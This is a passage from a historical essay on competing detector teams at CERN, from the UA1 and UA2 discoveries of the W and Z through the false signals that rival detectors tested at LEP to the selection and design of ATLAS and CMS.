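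The dates give Krige some support. Only UA1 had submitted a paper by 25 January, so a journalist who saw both spokespersons would have thought UA2 more committed than it was. But UA2 had shown its own candidates four days earlier, so Schopper had its data to go on, though not its final judgement. The delay of 23 days is also too short to prove serious doubt, since a careful team could need that long to finish its background estimates. The published results can't show whether Darriulat was privately unconvinced.

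Darriulat gave his own account at a CERN symposium in September 2003, on the twentieth anniversary of the discoveries. He declined to retell the well-known stories about the first seminars and did not mention the press conference. He called the competition lively but relatively unimportant, "more a kind of game", and said that UA2 enjoyed being faster or cleverer than UA1 when it could. He was prouder that UA2 had resisted pressure to publish sooner than it wanted, and said the point was "to behave as if we were the only experiment". He did not name the people who had applied the pressure.

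Darriulat may have softened his story because he was giving an anniversary talk at CERN, but he confirms the pressure, and the rest of his account is compatible with Krige's. Krige describes how CERN's management used UA2's reputation, while Darriulat describes how UA2 decided what to publish. UA2 kept control of its analysis and the date of its paper, but had less control over what people would infer when its spokesperson sat beside the Director-General.

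### The Z

Physicists can calculate the Z's mass directly from its decays into an electron and a positron. But these decays are about ten times rarer than decays of a W into an electron and a neutrino, so each team could expect only about one in the 1982 data.

According to Darriulat, UA2 most likely recorded a Z in 1982, before CERN announced the W. One of the event's two electrons had hit a magnet coil, and the team could not identify it. UA2 did not claim a discovery, and Darriulat thought there would have been no point in making a fuss about the event.

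The next run, in April and May 1983, gave UA1 about 118 inverse nanobarns of data. The team set up a fast analysis for events with two electron-like clusters or two muons. Di Lella and Rubbia report that 152 events had two clusters with more than 25 GeV of transverse energy each. In six of these, an isolated track pointed to at least one cluster, and in four of the six, isolated tracks pointed to both. UA1 also found one decay into two muons. Denegri says that the team decided to publish when it had four electron events from 55 inverse nanobarns and could see no background. Arnison, Astbury and colleagues (1983) reported the result in *Experimental Observation of Lepton Pairs of Invariant Mass around 95 GeV/c2*, in the issue of 7 July.

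UA2 chose to wait for more data. *Evidence for Z0 → e+e- at the CERN p̄p Collider* (Bagnaia, Banner and colleagues, 1983) used 131 inverse nanobarns of data, more than twice as much as UA1 had when it decided to publish. The journal received the paper on 11 August and printed it on 15 September. Darriulat puts UA2's delay at nearly two months, but the issues containing the two teams' papers are dated ten weeks apart.

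The UA2 team started with 7,427 events that had two clusters and a combined mass of more than 50 GeV. It kept the 24 in which both clusters were compact and had little energy behind them. In eight of these, at least one cluster passed every test for an electron, and in three of those eight, both did. All eight events had masses of around 90 GeV, and one of them was the event from 1982.

The team estimated the background by treating the chance that one jet in an event would be mistaken for an electron as independent of the chance for the other. If one jet in a hundred passes a test, for example, both jets pass in only one pair in ten thousand. The team relaxed the requirements on one cluster to obtain a larger sample of jets and measured how often the other cluster still passed. It calculated a background of 0.03 events for the eight candidates and 0.0002 for the three best. One of those three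 also contained an energetic photon, which the team expected in only about one Z decay in 200. The chance of at least one such decay among eight events is about 4%, so the event was odd but not alarming, though both teams later reported stranger ones.

The table compares the first results. The errors on the Z masses are statistical first and systematic second.

| | UA1: W | UA2: W | UA1: Z | UA2: Z |
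|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (inverse nanobarns) | 18 | 19 central, 16 forward | 55 at the decision to publish | 131 |
| Candidates | 6 | 4 | 4 electron pairs, 1 muon pair | 8 electron pairs |
| Expected background | Negligible; no total given | Less than 0.2 central (above 25 GeV) and 0.2 forward (above 15 GeV) | None visible | 0.03 |
| Mass (GeV) | 81 ± 5 | 80 +10/−6 | 95.2 ± 2.5 ± 3.0 | 91.9 ± 1.3 ± 1.4 |
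| Issue date (1983) | 24 February | 17 March | 7 July | 15 September |

UA2 measured the Z mass more accurately than UA1. By 1991 the LEP experiments had measured it at 91.175 GeV, 0.7 GeV below UA2's first value and 4 GeV below UA1's, though the 4 GeV gap was still within UA1's errors. UA2 was more precise largely because its calorimeter was easier to calibrate. It was small and modular, and the team could often recheck it with electrons of known energy. UA1's calorimeter was much harder to recalibrate.

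More data did not remove this problem. By the end of 1985 UA1 had 290 decays of the W into electrons and UA2 had 251. UA1 measured masses of 82.7 GeV for the W and 93.1 GeV for the Z, while UA2 measured 80.2 and 91.5. UA1's uncertainty on its energy scale was about 3 GeV in both cases, two to three times its statistical error. Its values were higher than UA2's for both particles, as they would be if its calorimeter read slightly high. UA1 could not have checked for this error using its own W and Z events without already knowing the masses, so UA2's measurements were useful even though both discoveries were correct.

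### Speed, caution and credit

The accelerator's performance affected the timing of the discoveries more than either team did. Its peak luminosity rose about fiftyfold between 1981 and 1982 and more than threefold again in 1983. Darriulat says that UA2 saw the W and Z as soon as the luminosity allowed, and at the same time as UA1. Rivalry could only have changed how long each team took to analyse and publish its data, which was a matter of weeks.

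UA1 beat UA2 each time, by a day at the seminars, three weeks with the W paper and ten weeks with the Z paper. The risk of coming second may have hurried UA1, but Denegri does not give this as a reason for publishing the Z when it did. CERN did not need to hurry either, since Fermilab's collider was still four years from operation, and Darriulat says that his team had no competition to fear from other laboratories. If CERN had waited for UA2's paper before announcing the W, the announcement would have come three weeks later and CERN would still have been first.

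Rivalry also slowed UA2 down. Darriulat admits that the pressure to publish made his team "almost overreact", and he blames it for the delay with the Z. Almost nobody in UA2 disagreed with waiting, and the older members supported it fully. Waiting produced a better measurement, and UA2's results remained independent of UA1's. But the team was not quite behaving as if it were alone, because its timing was partly a reaction to the pressure.

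The discoveries give only a limited test of rivalry as a safeguard, because UA1 was right. If UA1 had been wrong about the W, UA2's seminar would have given Schopper one chance to find out before the press conference. UA1's paper on the Z had been in print for five weeks when the journal received UA2's, so UA2 could have corrected a false claim but not prevented it.

The public cared most about the contest between CERN and the United States. Crease quotes a New York Times headline, "Europe 3, U.S. Not Even Z-Zero", and writes that the defeat shook American physicists. They abandoned a half-built collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island, for a much larger machine that could regain the lead. Congress cancelled the larger machine about ten years later.

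Rubbia and van der Meer received the 1984 Nobel Prize in Physics. No member of UA2 shared it, and Darriulat did not think any should have. He thought the real achievement was producing the particles, which other teams could have detected just as well with other instruments. He also thought it impossible to single out a few people in UA2. UA2's physicists had never expected to take the prize from Rubbia by publishing first, so they lost little by waiting for more data.

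## 1983–2000: False signals tested by rival detectors, from UA1 to LEP

By the summer of 1984, UA1 and UA2 had both reported events that the standard model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, did not seem to explain. Both teams were still analyzing data from runs that had ended in July 1983, and the collider then stood idle for 14 months, so neither could check its odd events by recording more. According to Physics Today's *UA1 at CERN says it has candidates for sixth quark, top* (1984), Rubbia told American physicists that the "desert" some theories predicted at these energies was "blooming already".

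Hall, Jaffe and Rosner, in *Interpretation of Unusual Events from CERN and DESY*, reviewed the events and the known processes that might imitate them. The table lists the main ones. UA1's result on jet masses comes from Rubbia's *Physics Results of the UA1 Collaboration at the CERN Proton-Antiproton Collider* (1984).

| Unexpected result | UA1 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z decays with an energetic photon | 2 of 9 | 1 of 8 |
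| A single jet opposite missing energy | 6 | Coverage too limited for a comparable search |
| A single photon opposite missing energy | 2 | 1 candidate |
| Apparent Ws with more than 25 GeV of transverse momentum | 0 of 43 | 3, with about 1 expected |
| Pairs of muons with a low combined mass | 10 | Could not detect muons |
| A bump near 150 GeV in the masses of groups of jets | None | About 3 sigma |

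### Z decays with an extra photon

UA2 had found one Z decay with an energetic photon, and UA1 found two more, one among its four decays into electrons and the other among its five into muons. In all three events, the combined mass of the photon and the two leptons (the electrons or muons) matched the Z's.

A charged particle can emit a photon as it is created, a process called internal bremsstrahlung, but the photon usually has little energy or stays very close to the particle. Hall and colleagues report a UA2 calculation that about 1% of decays should be at least as unusual as UA2's own event, which gives an 8% chance of seeing one among eight decays. A simulation gave 13%, or 25% if physicists also counted decays in which the detector could not separate the photon from an electron.

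If the 1% rate applied to all 17 decays from the two teams combined, the chance of three or more such events would be about 1 in 1,600. The 25% figure implies a rate of about 3.5% per decay, which raises the chance to about 2%. Before seeing the events, nobody had decided which decays to count as similar, so the smaller probability exaggerates the evidence.

Theorists suggested that the photons came from excited electrons, from a new particle without spin or from a Z made of smaller parts. Hall and colleagues compared these ideas and bremsstrahlung with the events, and found that bremsstrahlung fitted best. In each event the photon was close to one of the leptons, as bremsstrahlung predicts, whereas a composite Z would usually emit it far from both. This made a new particle less likely but did not explain why there were so many photons.

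The excess did not persist as the teams collected more data. By the end of 1985, according to Di Lella, UA1 had 54 Z decays into electrons or muons and UA2 had 39 into electrons. The second detector had made a false signal more convincing, because each team's odd events seemed to confirm the other's. The detectors were independent, but both early samples were tiny and physicists had noticed the pattern after the fact.

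### Monojets

UA1 also looked for invisible particles by searching for missing energy alone. It removed cosmic rays and stray beam particles, then kept events whose missing transverse energy was more than four times the measurement error. For an event with 80 GeV of transverse energy, this meant at least 25 GeV missing. Rubbia reports that 77 events passed, of which 50 were already identified as W decays. The other 27 included six that physicists called monojets, with one jet and more than 30 GeV missing on the opposite side. One had a 48 GeV jet opposite 59 GeV of missing energy. Two more events had a single photon instead of a jet.

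Several known processes can produce a monojet. A W can decay into a neutrino and a tau, which then decays into a few hadrons and another neutrino. A Z can recoil against a jet and decay into two neutrinos. A bottom or charm quark can pass most of its energy to a neutrino. The detector can also mismeasure one jet of an ordinary pair.

UA1 judged that none of these explained the sample. It expected about two events from taus and fewer than 0.1 from heavy quarks, and thought only one of the six events looked like a tau decay. It also discounted Zs that decay into neutrinos, because it had seen no jets above 25 GeV alongside its Ws or its visible Zs. The absence of such jets was weak evidence, because UA1 had only nine visible Zs.

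Hall and colleagues obtained larger backgrounds. They cited an estimate of nearly two tau events among four of the monojets, although it fell to 0.6 without decays into four or more pions. They expected about one event from Zs with more than 25 GeV of transverse momentum, where UA1 had six. They still concluded that physicists could not easily dismiss five of the monojets and one of the photon events. In 1984, therefore, outside experts could see weaknesses in the claim but could not refute it.

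Other theorists were already trying to explain the monojets with supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a heavier partner. In one version, squarks (the partners of quarks) weighed about 100 GeV and decayed into a quark and a photino, the photon's partner. The quark would produce a jet, and the photino would escape with about 50 GeV. *Testing supersymmetry interpretations of anomalous missing-pT events* compared three scenarios and found that UA1's data favoured one in which monojets were the most common result. No one had yet established that the signal was real, and it turned out to be false.

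Physicists reached the standard explanation by adding up the small backgrounds. They nicknamed the sum the "Altarelli cocktail", after the theorist Guido Altarelli. *Missing transverse energy events and the standard model* (Ellis, Kleiss and Stirling, 1985) examined how many such events known physics should produce. A calculation from Bologna, *bb̄x and W → ντ backgrounds for the UA1 monojet signal*, found that taus and bottom quarks might account for three of the five monojets with more than 40 GeV missing. UA1 had tested the explanations largely one at a time, but a process too rare to explain six events could still explain one or two of them.

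UA2 could do little to help, because a jet could escape through its gaps near the beam and leave what looked like a monojet. Darriulat, writing in CERN's *Prestigious Discoveries* (2003), calls both detectors "mediocre" at catching everything that came out of a collision. UA1's central calorimeters also had gaps, and their cells were too large and not aimed at the collision point. He says the detectors were good enough for Ws but not for monojets or the top quark, and that both teams proposed upgrades mainly for this reason. UA2 carried out its upgrade for the runs that began in 1987, but UA1 never completed its own.

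UA1 corrected its own claim once it had more data. *Missing-energy results from the UA1 experiment* reports that the number and properties of the events matched what Ws, Zs and heavy quarks should produce. The team also found a clear signal of Ws decaying into taus, at the same rate as into electrons and muons. Di Lella counts 32 of these decays. Each appeared as a narrow jet with few tracks, opposite missing energy.

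The same data limited the theories the monojets had encouraged. *Events with large missing transverse energy at the CERN collider* used 715 inverse nanobarns, about five times as much data as the first analysis, and excluded squarks below 45 GeV and gluinos, the partners of gluons, below 53 GeV. These limits assumed a massless photino and held for each particle regardless of the other's mass. If the two had equal masses, the limit was 75 GeV. Later, at Fermilab's collider, *Search for squarks and gluinos from p̄p collisions at √s=1.8 TeV* raised the limits to 126 GeV for squarks and 141 GeV for gluinos in one version of the theory.

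The published papers show that UA1 changed its conclusion but contain little about who inside the team had pressed for the change. The best-known account is *Nobel Dreams* (1987), a story of ambition and rivalry by Gary Taubes, a journalist who had spent time with UA1. Darriulat objected strongly to Taubes's later retelling, which he criticised for "mistaking research for a horse race". He was UA2's spokesperson and a friend of many people in UA1, so he was not neutral either. Taubes is more useful as a source on the arguments inside UA1 than as a judge of anyone's motives.

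### The top quark at 40 GeV

Physicists had found the fifth quark, the bottom, in 1977 and expected it to have a heavier partner, the top. Experiments in Hamburg had ruled out a top below about 22 GeV. If the top was lighter than about 75 GeV, a W could decay into a top and a bottom. The top would then sometimes decay into another bottom, a lepton and a neutrino, leaving a lepton, two jets and missing energy.

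UA1 estimated from its known W decays that its data should contain about 180 decays into a 40 GeV top quark. About one top in nine would produce an electron and another one in nine a muon, giving 20 of each. The team's energy thresholds reduced this to about four of each, and it then required the lepton to be well separated from any jet. Physics Today gives the final expected total as three events.

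The electron search began with 152 candidates. UA1 removed 43 that came from photons turning into electron–positron pairs, then raised the energy threshold and tightened its tests for an isolated electron. Twelve events remained, and five of them had at least two jets. The team used six events with exactly two jets for its main result, three with an electron and three with a muon.

For each event, UA1 calculated the combined mass of the lepton, neutrino and both jets, which clustered near the W's mass of about 80 GeV. The combined mass of the lepton, neutrino and less energetic jet clustered near 40 GeV, while using the more energetic jet gave a broader spread that extended to higher masses. For three events, either choice was compatible with 40 GeV. For the other three, the team preferred the lower mass, partly because simulations showed that the less energetic jet was usually the right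 choice. Uncertainty in the jet energies added an error of about 10 GeV, so UA1 gave the range as 30 to 50 GeV.

UA1 presented the evidence at conferences in Lund and Dortmund in June and, as Physics Today notes, made a somewhat bolder claim in Dortmund. Michel Della Negra presented the six events at CERN on 3 July. Wikipedia's *UA1 experiment* quotes Rubbia telling the New York Times in June that the evidence "looks really good". More than a year earlier, a sign on Rubbia's door had given a mass near 40 GeV, so the team had a value in mind while developing the analysis.

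UA1 expected 0.1 background events with electrons and 0.25 with muons. The chance of six or more background events was about 1 in 530,000 (equivalent to 4.6 sigma) if those figures were right, but 1 in 12 if the true background was three events. The case for the top quark therefore depended almost entirely on the background estimate. According to Wikipedia, it became clear over the following months that UA1 had overlooked a significant source of background.

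The clustering of masses was also weaker evidence than it looked. When background falls steeply with energy and a team accepts only particles above certain thresholds, most of its events will lie just above those thresholds and can form a peak. Hall and colleagues gave this warning about a different cluster of UA1 and UA2 events near 160 GeV, but it applies equally to the top candidates.

UA2 was again a poor check because it could not detect the muons in half of the sample and measured missing energy poorly, a weakness that mattered more here than for the W. The signal was only about three events in UA1, so a UA2 search for electrons in the 1983 data could hardly have ruled it out.

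A Science 2.0 blog post about later searches calls UA1's signal "fake" and "soon retracted". Physicists took longer to exclude the mass range. UA1 repeated the search with the larger sample and in 1988 published a lower limit of 44 GeV, which ruled out most of its own range. UA2's upgraded detector raised the limit to 69 GeV in 1990. By then Fermilab's CDF was searching too, and Di Lella gives a limit of 89 GeV from the early searches at both laboratories.

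UA2 made a more original contribution by measuring the ratio of the W and Z masses, which depends slightly on the mass of the top quark. Combined with LEP's value for the Z mass, this ratio implied a top mass of about 160 GeV, with an uncertainty of +50/−60 GeV. Fermilab's physicists then found the top at about 174 GeV. UA2 was most useful when it measured something it was good at, which did not require repeating UA1's search.

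### UA2's own anomalies

UA2 also reported false signals, and UA1 could test some of them. UA2 had four events with an electron, energetic jets and missing energy. Three looked like Ws with more than 25 GeV of transverse momentum, where the team should have had about one. UA1 expected 1.5 such events among its 43 cleanest Ws and found none. According to Di Lella, its final sample of Ws agreed with theory over the whole range of transverse momentum.

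UA1 also looked for a peak in the masses of pairs and groups of jets and found none, although Rubbia limited this conclusion to the team's "present statistics and mass resolution". UA2 measured jets better, so UA1's result weakened the case for a 150 GeV bump but did not rule it out.

One of UA1's odd results proved to be real. In three of its ten muon pairs, both muons had the same charge. Hall and colleagues suggested that a neutral particle containing a bottom quark might have turned into its antiparticle before decaying, which would reverse the charge of the muon it produced. Darriulat credits UA1 with early evidence of this effect, and the ARGUS experiment in Hamburg established it in 1987. A stricter rule against publishing odd events would have kept this result from being published, along with the monojets.

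### Four detectors at LEP

In 1982 CERN chose four detectors, ALEPH, DELPHI, L3 and OPAL, for LEP, which ran from 1989 to 2000. It chose four partly because the ring had room for several and more than a thousand physicists wanted to work on what would be CERN's main machine for a decade. Having four also provided insurance against technical failure. OPAL relied mostly on proven techniques, while ALEPH and DELPHI used more ambitious trackers and L3 concentrated on measuring electrons, photons and muons precisely.

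All four were general-purpose detectors and could test most of one another's claims, which UA2 had not been able to do for UA1. If one team saw something that the other three did not, physicists also had a better idea of where to look for the mistake.

The teams published separately, then combined their results through joint working groups. To measure the Z mass, each team recorded how often collisions produced a Z at several energies around 91 GeV and fitted a curve to find the peak. If four teams each have an independent error of size s and all share an error c, the error on their average is √(s²/4 + c²). Averaging over four detectors halves the independent error but leaves the shared error unchanged.

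Each team's error on the Z mass was about 3 MeV, including about 1.7 MeV from the uncertainty in LEP's beam energy, which was common to all four. The independent part was therefore about 2.4 MeV, and the formula gives a combined error of 2.1 MeV. This matches the error in the result Peter Zerwas reports in CERN's symposium volume, 91,187.5 ± 2.1 MeV. More detectors would have reduced the combined error only slightly, because most of it came from the accelerator.

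The beam energy also changed unexpectedly. The Moon's tides stretched the 27-kilometre ring by about a millimetre, enough to change the energy by several MeV. Electric current leaking from a nearby railway ran along the beam pipe and disturbed the magnets. The accelerator team discovered these effects by measuring the beam energy directly, using the spin of the electrons. Comparing the four detectors' results could not have revealed them, since all four would have found the same wrong mass.

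### ALEPH's four-jet events

In November 1995 CERN raised LEP's collision energy from 91 GeV to between 130 and 136 GeV. ALEPH searched the new data for pairs of heavy particles that each decayed into two jets. Four jets can form two pairs in three ways, so the team chose the pairing with the closest masses, then added the two masses.

ALEPH found 16 four-jet events where it expected about nine. Nine of the 16 had a total mass close to 105 GeV, in a narrow range where the team expected less than one. This cluster was a far stronger signal than the overall excess, but ALEPH had not predicted an excess at 105 GeV, so the global significance, which allows for a chance cluster at any mass in the search range, was lower than the local significance.

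DELPHI, L3 and OPAL had each recorded a similar amount of data and found no comparable cluster. ALEPH might still have been right if its selection was better at finding such events. The four teams therefore formed a joint working group, which compared their selections on simulated and real data and found that the other detectors were sensitive enough to have seen the signal. The teams had to share details of their methods for this comparison, which they could safely do because each had already completed its own analysis.

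The disagreement continued because ALEPH saw more events near the same mass in 1996, at higher energies. In 1997 CERN ran LEP at 130 to 136 GeV again to repeat the original conditions, and ALEPH found no new excess. The team published the result and concluded that the first events had probably been a chance fluctuation.

Rival detectors did more to correct this false signal than any other described here. The other three teams cast doubt on it within months, which gave CERN a reason to repeat the run. But it took ALEPH's own new data to rule out the possibility that ALEPH could detect something the others could not.

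### The Higgs hint and the closure of LEP

LEP's last false signal came just before CERN was due to dismantle the machine. Physicists expected LEP to produce a Higgs boson together with a Z, so the heaviest Higgs it could make weighed roughly the collision energy minus the Z's 91 GeV. In 2000 CERN raised the energy as high as it could and collected much of the data near 206.5 GeV, which put the limit at about 115 GeV. A Higgs of that mass would usually decay into two bottom quarks, and the Z into two other quarks, so many of the events would again have four jets.

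ALEPH reported an excess of about 3 sigma at a mass near 115 GeV, mainly from a few four-jet events. L3 had a weaker excess, including one event with two bottom-like jets and missing energy, as expected if the Z had decayed into neutrinos. DELPHI and OPAL found nothing significant. CERN had planned to stop LEP at the end of September, but extended the run until 2 November to collect more data. On 3 November, the teams presented a combined significance of 2.9 sigma.

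Many LEP physicists asked for another run in 2001. CERN needed the tunnel for the LHC, so another year would have delayed the new collider and added to its cost. CERN also had to consider that Fermilab's upgraded collider might find the Higgs during the delay. CERN's advisory committees could not agree, and on 8 November Luciano Maiani, the Director-General, decided to close LEP.

According to CERN's *The long hunt for the Higgs boson*, physicists were also seriously considering how to raise LEP's maximum energy. A longer run at the same energy could have strengthened the evidence for a Higgs at 115 GeV, but would have done little to help find a heavier one.

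The four teams published their final combined results in 2003, after improving their calibrations and background estimates. For each team, the table gives the probability that background alone would look at least as much like a 115 GeV Higgs as the team's data did.

| Data | Probability from background alone |
|---|---|
| ALEPH | 0.3% |
| L3 | 33% |
| OPAL | 50% |
| DELPHI | 79% |
| All four combined | 9% |

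The combined 9% corresponds to about 1.7 sigma by the two-sided convention the LEP teams used, or 1.3 sigma by the one-sided convention now usual for discoveries. The excess came almost entirely from ALEPH. If CERN had built only ALEPH, its managers would have had to decide whether to delay the LHC based on a 3-sigma signal, whereas with only DELPHI they would have seen no hint of one.

The other detectors had not shown that ALEPH was wrong. The combined data were also reasonably compatible with a 115 GeV Higgs, so the teams could exclude only masses below 114.4 GeV. Maiani had to decide before the significance fell, and the LHC's schedule strongly influenced his choice. The LHC teams later found the Higgs at 125 GeV. LEP would have needed about 216 GeV to produce it with a Z, 7 GeV more than the machine ever reached.

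## 1990–2008: How ATLAS and CMS were chosen and built

CERN began choosing detectors for the LHC about ten years before it closed LEP. The LHC's planners wanted a collision rate so high that about 20 proton collisions would overlap each time two bunches crossed. Under the 1992 plans, bunches would cross every 15 nanoseconds. A detector would have to pick out the rare interesting collisions and survive years of intense radiation, and nobody yet had the technology to build one.

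After a workshop at Aachen in 1990, CERN set up a committee to review research on detector technology. *The LHC Experimental Programme* (Eggert and Hoogland, 1992) reports more than 25 approved projects involving about 1,000 physicists. This research started before CERN had approved any detector, so the future rivals developed much of their technology under the same reviewers.

### Four concepts

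In March 1992 more than 600 physicists met at Evian, on Lake Geneva, to hear the first proposals. Gianotti (2017), in *25 years of the LHC experimental programme*, counts twelve, four of them for general-purpose detectors. Europhysics News and CERN Courier's *Early days* (2008), a reprint of reports from that spring, describe the four. Each design depended on its choice of magnet. A solenoid is a cylindrical coil around the beam line that produces a field parallel to the beams, while a toroid's field circles them.

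| Concept | Main magnet | Designers' priorities |
|---|---|---|
| ASCOT | Superconducting toroid without an iron core, 24 m long | Measuring muons accurately without the inner tracker |
| EAGLE | Iron toroid, with a 2 tesla solenoid around the inner tracker | A balance of electrons, photons, muons, jets and missing energy |
| CMS | One 4 tesla solenoid, 15 m long | Measuring muons, photons and electrons to better than 1% at 100 GeV |
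| L3+1 | The existing magnet of LEP's L3 detector, with the detector raised about a metre to the LHC's beams | Muons and electrons, and in one version photons |

CERN planned to build only two detectors because money was limited. CERN Courier's *Towards a Higgs boson* (2013) says everyone understood that there were resources for only two, and ATLAS's first spokesperson says the same in CERN's *Interview with Peter Jenni* (2013). The beams could meet at eight points on the ring. LEP's detectors occupied four, and the accelerator needed two more for cleaning and disposing of the beams, which left two for new caverns. There was also room for a third detector, because L3+1 would have stayed in its LEP hall.

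Eggert and Hoogland also explained why CERN wanted more than one detector. They wrote that no single detector was likely to be the best for every signal the LHC might produce, and that the difficult conditions made "some redundancy and overlap" desirable. Hoogland was CERN's director of research, so the article is better evidence of the laboratory's motives than any historians have cited for UA2. However, its argument was about instruments, and it did not claim that separate teams would catch each other's mistakes.

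These two aims conflict to some extent. Detectors need different strengths to cover every possible signal between them, but they can check each other's results only where they can detect the same signals.

### From four proposals to two

The ASCOT and EAGLE teams both wanted toroids and agreed to submit a joint letter of intent under the name ATLAS. The merged design combined ASCOT's superconducting toroid with EAGLE's 2 tesla solenoid, and used a lead and liquid-argon calorimeter, which both teams had considered. CERN expected CMS and L3+1 to merge too, but the two submitted separate letters by the deadline of 1 October 1992, L3+1 under its new name, L3P.

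Veterans of CERN's earlier contests led all three teams. Peter Jenni, who led ATLAS with Friedrich Dydak, had calibrated UA2's calorimeters. Michel Della Negra of CMS had presented UA1's top-quark candidates in 1984. Samuel Ting proposed L3P. His muon detector had lost to UA2 in 1978.

The LHC Committee, a group of expert reviewers, had to eliminate one proposal. In February 1993 the American Institute of Physics' *Decision Approaching on CERN's Proposed Large Hadron Collider* predicted that this would happen by April, "by merger or attrition". The decision took seven rounds of meetings between the teams and the committee's referees. On 8–9 June the committee provisionally recommended that ATLAS and CMS prepare technical proposals, with a further review in November.

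Neither CERN Courier nor Jenni explains why the committee preferred CMS to L3P. The American Institute of Physics article describes the two as quite similar. The CMS team put its innermost trackers right against the beam pipe, where the radiation was worst, while the L3P team kept them further away and so needed a larger detector. L3P had the advantage of using an existing hall, which would have left a new hall free for a detector to study heavy-ion collisions. Papers filed with the committee by CERN (1993) include a report on building L3P in stages and a summary of meetings between CMS and L3P, so the teams had at least discussed their plans with each other.

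Rejecting L3P also left CERN with two different kinds of magnet. If the committee had chosen both solenoids, the detectors would have been more alike and a less independent check on each other. That similarity may have counted against L3P, but cost or technical doubts may have too.

CMS had grown out of the UA1 group of Carlo Rubbia, who was CERN's Director-General during the contest. This was another reason to use outside referees, because Rubbia could hardly have seemed neutral if he had made the choice himself. CERN Courier attributes the decision to the committee.

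CERN approved the two detectors in stages. ATLAS and CMS presented their technical proposals in December 1994, on the day the CERN Council approved the LHC. According to Europhysics News, the Council also froze CERN's budget for three years. Europhysics News reported that by January 1996 the committee had recommended both detectors, but CERN had not formally approved either. CERN approved the technical proposals later that year, and on 1 July 1997 Christopher Llewellyn Smith, Rubbia's successor, approved construction.

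CERN placed the detectors on opposite sides of the ring. The same pairs of bunches meet at both points, so the two teams receive almost equal amounts of data.

### The two designs

The table compares the detectors as built. The energy errors are approximate design values and include only the part that shrinks as energy rises.

| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 44 m long, 25 m across, 7,000 tonnes | About 21 m long, 15 m across, more than 12,000 tonnes |
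| Magnets | 2 tesla solenoid around the tracker; three superconducting toroids outside the calorimeters | One solenoid, designed for 4 tesla, around the tracker and most of the calorimeters |
| Tracker | Silicon pixels and strips, then gas-filled straw tubes with about 350,000 readout channels | Silicon pixels and strips only |
| Electromagnetic calorimeter | Lead plates in liquid argon, folded like an accordion | About 76,000 lead tungstate crystals |
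| Photon energy error (E in GeV) | 10%/√E | 3%/√E |
| Muon system | Chambers in the toroids' field, able to measure momentum on their own | Chambers in the iron around the solenoid, used together with the tracker |

Jenni says ATLAS chose toroids because they left the calorimeters almost free of magnetic constraints, which helped the team measure jets, and because they strongly bent even particles that emerged at small angles to the beam line. A solenoid hardly bends such particles because they travel nearly parallel to its field, but they cross a toroid's field almost at right angles. The drawback was that the team had to know the positions of the muon chambers to within a few hundredths of a millimetre across a detector the size of a large building.

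CMS's stronger solenoid made its tracker more precise. A 100 GeV particle moving straight out from the beam line follows an arc with a radius of about 83 metres in CMS's 4 tesla field and 167 metres in ATLAS's 2 tesla field. Over the same length of track, its path in CMS departs twice as far from a straight line. But most of CMS's calorimeters had to fit inside the coil, which left less depth for absorbing jets.

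Both teams can detect electrons, photons, muons, jets and missing energy, so each can test most of what the other reports, as the LEP teams could.

### Measuring a Higgs from two photons

The search for the Higgs boson was crucial to the design of CMS, according to Della Negra (2017). In *Experimental Techniques*, Fournier and Serin used the same search as a benchmark for comparing ATLAS and CMS. If the Higgs was light, one of the clearest signs would be its decay into two photons. This decay is rare, and other processes produce many more photon pairs, so the teams would be looking for a small bump on a large, smooth background.

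CERN Courier notes that a light Higgs has a natural width of less than 10 MeV, so the width of the bump depends entirely on measurement errors. The mass formula given earlier, m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ), leads to

δm/m = ½ √[(δE₁/E₁)² + (δE₂/E₂)² + (δθ / tan(θ/2))²],

where δ marks the error on each quantity. Suppose a 125 GeV Higgs decays at rest into two photons of 62.5 GeV each. Using only the energy errors in the table, ATLAS would measure each photon to about 1.3% and the mass to about 1.1 GeV. CMS would measure each photon to about 0.4% and the mass to about 0.3 GeV. Uneven calibration adds to both errors and reduces CMS's advantage. A narrow bump has less background under it, and halving the width improves the significance by about 40%.

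The difference comes from how the calorimeters work. CMS's crystals both stop the photon and give off the light that the team measures, so nearly the whole shower of particles contributes to the signal. In ATLAS, the lead absorbs most of the energy and the argon records only a sample, whose size varies from one photon to the next.

The teams also face different systematic errors. Radiation darkens CMS's crystals, which partly recover when the beams stop. The team measures the crystals' transparency with laser pulses and corrects the photon energies, but a mistake in this correction would make the measured mass drift over time. ATLAS's liquid argon does not darken, but photons have to pass through the solenoid and the wall of the argon vessel before they reach the calorimeter. The team uses a simulation to estimate how much energy the photons lose on the way, and if the simulated detector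 contains less material than the real one, the corrected energies will be too low.

Errors in the angle θ also arise differently in the two detectors. ATLAS's calorimeter has several layers in depth, so physicists can trace a photon back towards the collision that produced it. CMS's main calorimeter has only one layer of crystals, so its physicists use the tracks of other particles to decide which of the overlapping collisions produced the photons. If they choose the wrong collision, they get the wrong angle.

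Because of these differences, a fault in one calorimeter is unlikely to produce a bump at the same mass in both experiments. The teams are less independent in how they set the energy scale, because both use Z decays into electrons and then use simulation to apply the result to photons. If both overestimated photon energies by 1%, both would measure the Higgs mass about 1.25 GeV too high, and comparing their results would not reveal the error. Such an error can shift a real bump but would not normally create a false one.

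### What the teams shared

The common research programme continued to help both teams after CERN had chosen them. For example, CMS physicists pioneered a process for making radiation-resistant chips that all the LHC experiments later used. The teams also bought some standard equipment, such as power supplies and electronics racks, through common contracts. The LHC Committee reviewed both detectors, and its cost-review group examined both budgets.

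Both teams simulate their detectors with Geant, a program that follows particles through matter, and analyse data with ROOT. They also store and process data on the same computing grid, which Hoecker says now has 1.4 million processing cores in 170 data centres. But each team writes its own detector description, trigger and reconstruction software, and keeps its calibration, event selection and unpublished results to itself.

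Sharing the grid is relatively harmless, because computing faults usually lose or delay data rather than create a signal. Sharing Geant is riskier, because if it described electron or photon showers wrongly, both teams could make the same mistake. To reduce this risk, they tested pieces of their detectors in beams of known particles and compared the results with Geant's simulations.

Both teams made the same error when planning the Higgs search. In CERN's essay *The long hunt for the Higgs boson*, an ATLAS physicist recalls that the studies of the 1990s all used the simplest approximation of the theory of quarks and gluons, which often greatly underestimated the background. Better calculations later doubled the expected signal from the main way of producing a Higgs, which partly offset the error. Comparing the two teams' forecasts could not have exposed the problem, because both used the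 same approximation.

### What the detectors cost

When CERN approved construction in 1997, it capped the cost of materials at 475 million Swiss francs per detector. This was close to the American Institute of Physics article's 1993 figure of about $300 million, then worth roughly 450 million francs.

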